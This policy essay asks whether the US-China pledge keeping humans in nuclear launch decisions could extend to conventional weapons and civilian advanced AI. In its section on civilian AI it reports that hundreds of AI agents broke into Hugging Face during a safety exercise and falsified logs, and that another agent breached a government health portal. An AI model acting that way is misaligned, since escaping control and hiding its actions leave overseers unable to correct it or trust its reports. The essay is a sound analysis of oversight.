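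A pledge can also be useful inside the government that makes it. Suppose a contractor offers Strategic Command software that sends orders straight to the missiles without launch crews. An official can object that the design lacks the "positive human actions" in section 1638, and a congressional committee can ask how the command answered the objection before it approves the money. Without a stated standard, the official would have to persuade superiors that crews were worth keeping. A pledge's wording can also influence new rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command.

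Officials can enforce a standard only if they know what it requires. Nobody at the 2025 workshop could name a test for new uses of AI in NC3, and the pledges don't include one. A pledge that covers only the launch decision, such as the Lima statement, would also give the official in the example no grounds to challenge a bad warning filter.

Domestic oversight is also much weaker in China and Russia, where no independent legislature can question the military about its software. Xi could order the missile force to follow the Lima principle, but the public would be unlikely to learn if the force disobeyed. The United States would therefore be unwise to give up anything it needs for its security in return for a Chinese or Russian pledge it can't check. It can still benefit from keeping its own pledge, since a false launch by an American machine would be a disaster for Americans whatever China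 and Russia did.

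## Whether the agreement can extend to other military force

A state benefits from keeping machines out of its nuclear launch decisions regardless of what its rivals do. This isn't true of every weapon, since an army that requires a soldier to approve each drone strike may lose ground to one that doesn't. Four conditions made the nuclear pledge easy, and they are a rough test of how far human control could extend to other kinds of force.

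### Why the nuclear pledge was easy

The pledge matched existing practice, so neither country had to scrap a weapon or cancel a programme. A rule that requires such changes draws opposition from the officers who use the affected system and the companies that sell it.

The agreement on nuclear launch decisions also required neither side to give up an advantage it wanted, since a country that could survive a first strike has little to gain from automating its launch decision. But if machines could win battles, each side would have to consider what would happen if it kept the rule and its rival didn't.

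Decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare, and only states make them. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Requiring human approval takes almost no staff or attention. Two presidents can promise this because they control the weapons, but they could not promise as confidently that every platoon commander would do so before using other kinds of force.

Both sides feared the same disaster, so each had a selfish reason to prevent its own errors as well as its rival's. That reason is weaker if a machine's mistakes would mainly harm the enemy or civilians in another country.

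These conditions come from a single case, and states have sometimes agreed on limits without meeting all of them. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although such lasers would have had some military use. But armies had barely begun to acquire them, so they had to change little to comply with the ban.

### What Bessent announced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, shortly before their three-way meeting with Putin. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent used the term SI, short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for advanced AI.

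He described the agreement in three ways during the interview, and they differ a good deal in scope.

| Bessent's words | What a rule in these words would cover |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, including minor ones |
| "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Large actions, perhaps from start to finish |
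| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of large operations |

Taken literally, a requirement to involve a human in "any military decisions" would transform both armed forces, but a promise not to launch a major operation without human involvement would change almost nothing, because neither country lets software start a war.

Neither "major" nor "involved" is defined. If a general approves an air campaign on Monday and software chooses all the targets from Tuesday onwards, the general was involved in launching the operation, but most people would call the later strikes autonomous. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

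Trump's remarks don't settle whether the agreement can extend to other military force. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on super intelligence, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). At the White House the next day, he announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

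The Chinese readout is vaguer than Bessent's account. In the English version, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence is about AI as a whole and does not mention military decisions. The readout also presents this as Xi's own view. In Xinhua's Chinese text, the passage on what the two sides agreed covers a plan of action for the relationship and leaves out AI. Trump's part of the text mentions super intelligence only as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

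The American written record is no better. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the White House did not answer the Epoch Times's request for comment on the agreement before the newspaper published its story.

Beijing does not seem to have confirmed Bessent's account, but its silence is only weak evidence against it. China's main readout from Lima had also left out agreed language, and its 2025 white paper already called for human control of weapons. The two presidents probably agreed on something like this in conversation, and Bessent probably made it sound more precise than it was.

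The Lima statement is much better documented, but it came with only a call for prudence in other military uses of AI. If Bessent is right, Trump and Xi have gone further on conventional force, but in a form that either could easily disown. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and a matching sentence in both readouts would be far stronger evidence than a television interview.

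American and Chinese experts had already looked for ways to limit AI risks together. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported on a proposal, linked to the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, for safeguards modelled on nuclear ones. A Chinese scholar told the newspaper that the two countries needed a shared definition of human control. Bessent's announcement two months later lacked one. Washington might take "involved" to mean that a commander approved an attack, while Beijing might take it to mean that an officer could have stopped it.

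Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. He warned that unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. The agreement as Bessent described it doesn't specify which decisions those are.

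### The votes and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about such weapons every year since 2023. In its First Committee, 161 states supported the text in 2024 and 156 in 2025. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group that wants a treaty, reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* that the October 2026 resolution won 163 votes. Russia opposed the resolution in 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025, after Trump returned to office.

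The Assembly's separate 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, asked for less and mainly called for more discussion. The United States had supported the 2024 version but joined Russia in voting against this one. These votes don't contradict Bessent, because a government that rejects even discussion at the UN might still accept limits it negotiates directly with China. But they suggest the administration would resist letting other countries interpret whatever Trump and Xi agreed.

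Negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its review conference met in Geneva in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying a Reuters report.

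Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text on autonomous weapons was weakened over a week of negotiations. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Friday's draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, they offered a draft to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

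Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept any negotiations. The conference dropped both terms and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Work on it will continue until 2028, with no guarantee that the result will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the outcome a significant achievement.

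Løvold works for Lex International, an organisation that favours a treaty, and in his headline he blames Russia and the United States equally. He is harder on Russia in his account of the last night, where he attributes specific refusals only to Russia. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also blamed Russia on Friday afternoon. But Løvold also describes American and Russian diplomats weakening the text together during the week, as they had at an expert meeting in September. So on the day Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement, American diplomats were resisting binding rules on weapons that attack without it.

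The two positions are compatible if the agreement with Xi covers only the launch of major operations, but hard to reconcile if it covers "any military decisions".

Neither Løvold nor Khaama Press names China among the countries that weakened the text. China can support a ban more easily than the United States can, because it defines the banned weapons narrowly. In papers for the convention since 2018, China has listed five features: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. Few militaries would want a weapon that they could not switch off. If a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban, a drone that chose its own targets but obeyed a recall signal would remain legal.

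The United States doesn't promise human approval of every attack either. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet that standard by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then letting the weapon select the individual targets. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use.

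The Pentagon appears to be moving towards more autonomy. Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them.

### Where human control becomes costly

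Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". His claim is true of only some uses of force. The table applies the four conditions to nuclear launch and four other cases.

| Use of force | Existing practice | Advantage given up | Who decides, and how often | Shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | People decide | Very little, if the force can survive a first strike | National leaders; not since 1945 | Nuclear war |
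| Large offensive operations | Leaders decide to begin | Little at the start, more once fighting begins | Leaders, rarely | War between major powers |
| Strikes on nuclear forces | Probably people, but a weapon could hit them unintentionally | Speed against mobile missiles | Commanders, perhaps often in a war | Nuclear escalation |
| Drones | Autonomy is spreading | Resistance to jamming, fewer operators | Junior soldiers, many times a day | None on a national scale |
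| Missile defence | Automatic modes are already in use | The survival of a ship or base | Crews, within seconds | Usually none, though errors can kill |

The decision to begin a large offensive is the most similar to the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders want to decide for themselves whether to go to war, and they rarely have to decide within seconds. An American or Chinese leader would therefore lose nothing by promising that a human will make this decision. That is also why the promise would achieve little unless it also covered what happens after the first order.

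Rival states would find it much harder to accept an agreement that covered other military force. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would want to find and hit ships, launchers and aircraft before these targets moved. A rule that a person must approve each new set of targets would slow down whoever obeyed it. Commanders might accept the rule for targets that could widen the war, such as ports in a country that had not yet joined, because leaders would want to make those choices themselves. Commanders would be less willing to accept it for every radar.

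A rule on conventional strikes against nuclear forces would do more for both countries' safety, because such a strike could push a government towards using its remaining weapons. Leaders would presumably want to approve a deliberate attack themselves, so the danger is an accidental one. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American drone searching for conventional launchers might destroy a nuclear one. Liao told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and this one deserves more study.

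The two governments could agree that a senior officer must approve each attack on a possible nuclear launcher, a missile-warning sensor or a nuclear command post. The United States would lose time as a result. DF-26 missiles threaten its ships and its bases as far away as Guam, and a launcher might fire or drive off while an officer reviewed the target. China could reduce the problem by making its nuclear launchers look different from its conventional ones, but this would show the Americans which launchers to look for. Neither side could tell after a strike whether a person had approved it. Still, both fear nuclear escalation enough that this seems the most promising extension of the Lima principle.

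Countries other than the United States and China can also attack nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones struck airfields that housed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. People had planned the operation for more than a year, so a machine did not start it on its own, but a rule between Washington and Beijing would not have covered it.

Drones fail all four conditions. Weapons with some autonomy have already caused concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to the Reuters reporting in Khaama Press, although human oversight of them varies. Armies want autonomy because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and an autonomous drone can still finish its attack. Autonomy also reduces the number of operators an army needs. If 100 drones each found a possible target in the same minute, and an operator needed 30 seconds to check one, the army would need 50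 operators to check every target within a minute, but only a few if it trusted the software.

Soldiers of the lowest ranks also make these decisions constantly, and so can armed groups that have signed no agreement. If a drone attacks a farmer misidentified as a soldier, the result is terrible for his family but doesn't endanger the state that sent the drone. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want human control mainly to protect people like him. Their moral and legal argument can be right even if it gives rival armies little selfish reason to agree. The states that signed the nuclear pledge didn't need such an argument because they were protecting themselves.

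A narrower rule on drones might still be possible. Governments could ban autonomous weapons that target people, for example, and allow those that attack only tanks or radars. But infantry are among the main targets in Ukraine, and Russia would not accept even the word "restrictions" in Geneva.

In missile defence, a strict requirement for human approval could get the defenders killed. A missile skimming over the sea may give a ship's crew less than a minute to respond, and several navies have guns and interceptors that can fire automatically once the crew turns on that mode. The Pentagon's directive makes special allowance for weapons that defend ships and bases under human supervision. Automatic defences can make deadly mistakes, as the Patriot accidents of 2003 showed, but an agreement that banned these systems would expose sailors to a risk that no navy would accept.

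A looser standard would suit these weapons better. The crew could decide when to switch on the automatic mode, restrict it to fast objects coming from certain directions and keep the power to stop it. Russia already counts limits on a weapon's targets and area of operation as human control, and both the American directive and China's definition allow such limits. But the exception would be hard to keep from spreading, because an army could send a drone to patrol above its own trenches, program it to attack anything that approached and call it a defensive weapon.

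## Whether the agreement can extend to advanced AI outside the military

The most capable AI systems belong to companies, and most of what they do has nothing to do with war. Some people nevertheless think that the motive behind the nuclear pledge could lead rival governments to limit these systems as well. The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers refuse to let machines beyond their control hold decisive power.
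2. The nuclear pledge shows this, because governments that agree on little else have made it.
3. Advanced civilian AI could come to hold decisive power.
4. Rival rulers could therefore accept limits on it, each for his own sake.

Few people make the full argument that agreement on nuclear launch decisions can extend to advanced AI outside the military. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, comes close in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that self-interest would lead the United States and China each to restrict AI they could not control, without needing to trust each other, and that they could then press other countries to follow. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence could end up in charge of China, and that no government wants a machine to unseat it. The people in the AI industry who recommended the Lima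 statement to the Trump administration as a model were relying on the nuclear part of this argument.

Other campaigners have drawn up "red lines", things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do. Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, signed one such list in Beijing in March 2024. It would rule out AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, and AI that carries out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Governments were still far from one in the autumn of 2026, when the United States and China were working out which accidents to report to each other.

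### Testing the argument

Rulers like to keep decisive power, but Soviet and North Korean leaders arranged for retaliation that might need little or no human judgement, because they feared that an enemy would kill them before they could order it. A government that expected to lose a race for advanced AI might also accept a system it only partly controlled.

The premise also depends on rulers noticing that they are giving power away. A launch order is a single event, and everyone involved knows what it means. Power over an economy could pass to AI through thousands of small choices, such as a bank letting it approve loans or a ministry letting it draft regulations. Each choice might be sensible and reversible, and the president would review none of them.

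The nuclear pledge is weak evidence about what rulers fear, because Biden and Xi gave up nothing to make it and could have made it without being afraid of machines. Giving up something valuable to keep a machine under control would be much stronger evidence, but neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have done that yet.

The claim that civilian AI could come to hold decisive power is disputed, but recent accidents have made it harder to dismiss. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These agents escaped control but gained nothing close to decisive power. Escaped agents could come closer to such power if AI gets better at building AI. Xue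 Lan, who runs an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says this process has already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that fear of uncontrolled AI will lead governments to an agreement. A fearful government can instead build AI that it controls better, or try to stay ahead of everyone else. Bessent favors staying ahead, and called American laboratories "our shield against SI" in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

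### The September summit

On 20 September 2026, a few days before Xi arrived at the White House, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not cover American controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Beijing had accepted the proposal by the end of the summit.

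War on the Rocks quotes both governments' readouts. According to the American one, the two countries agreed to establish the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange was to take place by November. The Chinese readout of the presidents' meeting proposed continued dialogue and joint work against the misuse of AI, and said that "AI must be kept under human control".

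That sentence is much broader than the Lima statement but has less standing. The passages that War on the Rocks quotes from the American readout contain nothing like it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel among the points the two sides agreed on AI, but not human control, so the sentence was probably Xi's own position. The two governments didn't even settle on a name for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence, which Trump prefers because "artificial means it's fake". China's announcements kept calling it AI.

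The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce said that He and Bessent would lead it under the existing economic consultations and had already held a first session. Both men have direct access to their presidents, which is an advantage. But the same consultations cover tariffs and coal, and the trade truce they extended in September lasts only until 10 January 2027. A quarrel over tariffs could easily end the talks on AI. World Journal's *落實元首共識* (2026) notes that the previous dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, met only once.

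It is also unclear what would lead the two sides to use the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would have fit Triolo's description but might not have met Chan's threshold of serious harm. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson thought both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command and control.

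Triolo added that both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents. Even then, a warning could come late. The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but according to its incident report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Even with a good channel, Washington could not have told Beijing before then what had happened.

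### What came of the November exchange

Chinese negotiators wanted the November session to start with definitions. A social media account run by China's state broadcaster, quoted in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*, said the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It said they should then settle which events to report, how fast, with what information, and the consequences of failing to report. These last points go well beyond a telephone line, because they imply some penalty for not reporting.

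Bessent described a softer agenda on 10 November. Minh Phương (2026), in *Trung Quốc*, reports that Bessent expected the two countries to share their experience of testing models before release, keep humans in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents. He had earlier suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Keeping such weapons from non-state groups is probably the easiest of these subjects to agree on, since it would not restrict either government.

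United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government seems to have published any result. Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, eight days before that date, had produced an understanding on military decisions. That understanding does not cover civilian AI.

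Trump's position has shifted. On 29 September he said he did not want to govern AI with Xi, because that would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. After Shenzhen he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. Meanwhile, his administration tightened controls on chips, and on 4 December China's Foreign Ministry complained of a "technological iron curtain" (Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026)).

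### Three limits that rivals might consider

The nuclear pledge was easy to make because it matched existing practice, gave up no advantage, depended on only a few leaders and guarded against a disaster that both sides feared. Limits on civilian AI meet these conditions less well, though some come closer than others.

| Limit on | Existing practice | Advantage given up | Who decides | Shared disaster |
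|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that escapes its operators' control | Developers try to prevent it and sometimes fail | None from an escape, some from closer supervision | Companies, whenever they run agents | Likely, if nobody can shut the system down |
| Autonomous cyber operations | Attackers already use AI | Speed and secrecy | Spy agencies, companies, criminals | Only in extreme cases, such as nuclear networks |
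| AI that builds its successors with little human involvement | Developers are moving towards it | Possibly the lead in AI | A few large developers | Possible, but experts disagree |

AI escaping human control is the best candidate for an agreement, because no government or company wants its own system to ignore instructions. There are signs of agreement on what to worry about. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that restrictions should target systems that might exceed their design limits or change their assigned goals by themselves, DonanımHaber reports. That is close to what Bessent seems to mean by uncontrollable agents. A rule could require developers to be able to stop any system they run and to report any that escapes. But companies sell agents because they can work for hours without supervision, and the closer supervision needed to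 follow such a rule would make them slower and more expensive.

Governments would find it much harder to give up autonomous cyber operations. Spying is useful, attackers want speed, and defenders need software that can respond as fast as the attack. Bessent already blames "dangerous" Chinese models for AI-based attacks. A narrower promise to keep autonomous software out of nuclear command networks and hospitals might be possible, because an accident there could be disastrous. But a government that received a warning through the incident channel would have to decide whether to believe it, because a spy agency could describe a deliberate break-in as the work of a runaway agent.

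The argument from fear should be strongest for AI that builds its successors. If each generation of AI designs a more capable one and people check less and less of the work, they could lose control without ever deciding to give it up. A lead in this kind of AI might also be worth the most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, published essays on 30 November calling for more caution, and the Chinese experts in Hong Kong rejected their calls for a slowdown. Gao said that development came before everything else. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, distrusted appeals from powerful people with interests of their own. He preferred civil aviation's model of safety standards and compulsory incident reporting.

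Gong's comparison with airline safety fits AI escape better than AI self-improvement. Airlines report near misses so that everyone can fly more safely, and no airline gains a decisive advantage by flying dangerously. But a developer that let AI do most of its research might gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

### Companies, rivalry and the missing threshold

Trump can keep a promise about nuclear launches on his own authority, but private companies own American AI, and he would need laws, contracts or heavy pressure to make them comply. Xi has more power over Chinese companies, but several of them publish their models for anyone to download, and no government can recall those models once people have copied them.

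The Lima statement also faced no lobbying, because no industry earned money from automatic nuclear launch. Limits on AI agents or self-improvement would cost some of the world's most valuable companies part of their future revenue. Gilad Abiri (2026), in the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would be more useful than discussing a general principle, and the companies would care about it far more.

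Rivalry makes each side suspicious of the other's motives for wanting a limit. Trump said after the September summit that China wanted "to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot", and put the American lead at a year or more. A cap on model capability would bind the leader first, while the follower worries that a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. Chris McGuire, who proposed the original American pledge, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

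*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate AI before it succeeded, and that the threat of sabotage could deter every state from trying. This deterrence might restrain AI development even if rivals shared no fear of AI itself, but each state would need to know what its rival was building, and a mistaken guess could start a conflict.

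A limit also needs a threshold, because an AI can escape to varying degrees, whereas a missile either leaves its silo or doesn't. Suppose an agent gets out of its test environment, reads a public website for four minutes and stops when an engineer cuts its connection. The company would have to report this under a rule that covers unauthorised access, but not under one that covers only serious harm. A low threshold could fill the channel with trivial messages and expose weaknesses in each country's laboratories, while a high one might delay the first message until after the damage. For self-improvement, the governments would have to decide whether people are still in charge when AI writes nearly all the code for a new model but researchers choose the experiments.

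### A ruler may want AI that is both obedient and powerful

Xi could be sincere in his statement about human control and still want China to build the most powerful AI in the world. War on the Rocks notes that Beijing judges the risks of AI partly by the security of the regime and the Communist Party. An autocrat could use a very capable and obedient system to watch his opponents, censor them and run security forces that would never join a coup. This would give him good reason to fund research on keeping AI obedient, but no reason to limit its capabilities. Beijing's plan to restrict exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack, which Anews mentions, also fits this motive because it would keep the tools in China without making them less capable.

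The Lima statement has the same gap, since it left China free to keep enlarging its arsenal. Democracies can also want control without restraint, as Bessent does when he insists that the United States "must stay ahead".

Agreement on control could even speed up the race, because rulers would deploy stronger systems if engineers made them more obedient. But if engineers can't make a system obey, rulers can keep control only by not building it. How much restraint a ruler would accept therefore depends on how likely he thinks he is to lose control.

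An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose two rival rulers are each deciding whether to build a self-improving system. If only one builds a system and it obeys him, he gains 40 and his rival loses 40. If both build one and both systems obey, neither ruler gains anything. If any system escapes, both rulers lose 100. Each system has the same chance of escaping, independently of the other. If that chance is 10 per cent, a ruler who builds alone can expect 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 100 = 26, compared with 0 if neither builds.

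| Chance that a system escapes | Only he builds | Only his rival builds | Both build | His best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | −46 | −19 | Build, whatever his rival does |
| 35% | −9 | −61 | −58 | Build only if his rival does |
| 50% | −30 | −70 | −75 | Don't build, whatever his rival does |

At 10 per cent, both rulers build and each can expect to lose 19, although both would be better off if neither built. An agreement could help them, but they would need inspections because each would gain by cheating. At 35 per cent, each would keep a promise as long as he believed the other was keeping his. A pledge might be enough if the two sides were open about what they were building. At 50 per cent, neither needs an agreement to refrain from building. A ruler with a survivable nuclear force who is asked to automate his launch decision is in roughly this position.

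Trump, Bessent and Gao all talk as though the top row describes their situation, while Tegmark assumes the bottom row does. Rulers might also disagree about how likely the danger is. If so, the one who saw more danger would hold back and the other would build anyway.

### The test ban and the cyber pledge

The hotline of June 1963 is an encouraging precedent for the incident channel because a limit on nuclear testing soon followed. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been trying since 1958, but had been unable to agree on how many inspections it would take to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they left underground tests out. Countries could detect the other kinds from outside the testing country, and the fallout from atmospheric tests had frightened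 people on both sides.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow probably didn't cause the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, since both followed the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty ended most of the fallout from nuclear tests, but it didn't slow the arms race much, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went on testing underground, and France and China refused to sign.

According to War on the Rocks, the hotline was followed in 1987 by an agreement to set up risk reduction centres in both countries, and in 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. A communication channel can therefore be extended to a new technology, though a warning sent through it doesn't oblige the other side to stop.

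In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and give its companies an advantage. They also set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for cybercrime. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep drop in break-ins by groups based in China. However, the drop had begun in mid-2014, so American indictments of Chinese officers or Xi's reorganisation of the army may have contributed more than the pledge. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which China denied.

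The 2015 promise between the United States and China covered only cyber theft for commercial gain, so a thief could claim to be serving national security. The thefts were also valuable, secret and easy to deny. The nuclear test ban, by contrast, covered acts that everyone could detect and whose harm reached everyone. An escaped AI system could hurt both countries, as fallout could, but outsiders might never learn where it came from, as with cyber theft. Autonomous cyber operations and AI self-improvement look much more like cyber theft than nuclear testing.

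An AI agreement could copy the test ban by limiting only what rivals can see. The two governments might forbid developers to release onto the open internet any agent that nobody can shut down, and leave laboratory research alone. That would be the easiest rule to check, but AI self-improvement would continue out of sight, as nuclear testing did underground.

### How far a shared fear could take them

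The best argument for extending the agreement doesn't depend on trust or a general slowdown. Both governments say that people must stay in control, both have named senior officials to discuss it, and advisers on both sides describe runaway systems in similar terms. A small number of companies train the most advanced models in huge data centres, and both the companies and the data centres are easier to monitor than the software on a drone. Accidents have already happened publicly, and a worse one could change leaders' view of the risk, as the Cuban missile crisis did in 1962. If it did, officials who already knew each other and had agreed on what to report could act much faster than officials starting from nothing.

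The nuclear pledge succeeded because nobody wanted AI to control launch decisions. But the advanced AI systems that might escape human control are also the ones that companies hope to sell and governments hope to use to gain an advantage over their rivals. Each government can believe that its own engineers will keep control and that the danger lies in the other country. An accident might reinforce that belief if Washington blamed a Chinese model or Beijing blamed an American one.

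For now, the case against extending the agreement to advanced AI outside the military seems stronger on every issue except AI escaping human control. On that issue, the United States and China could plausibly agree to report accidents and compare their tests. Limits on AI self-improvement would require leaders who fear losing control much more than Trump or Xi appears to. The clearest sign of such a change would be a government holding back a profitable model of its own because it doubted that anyone could control it.
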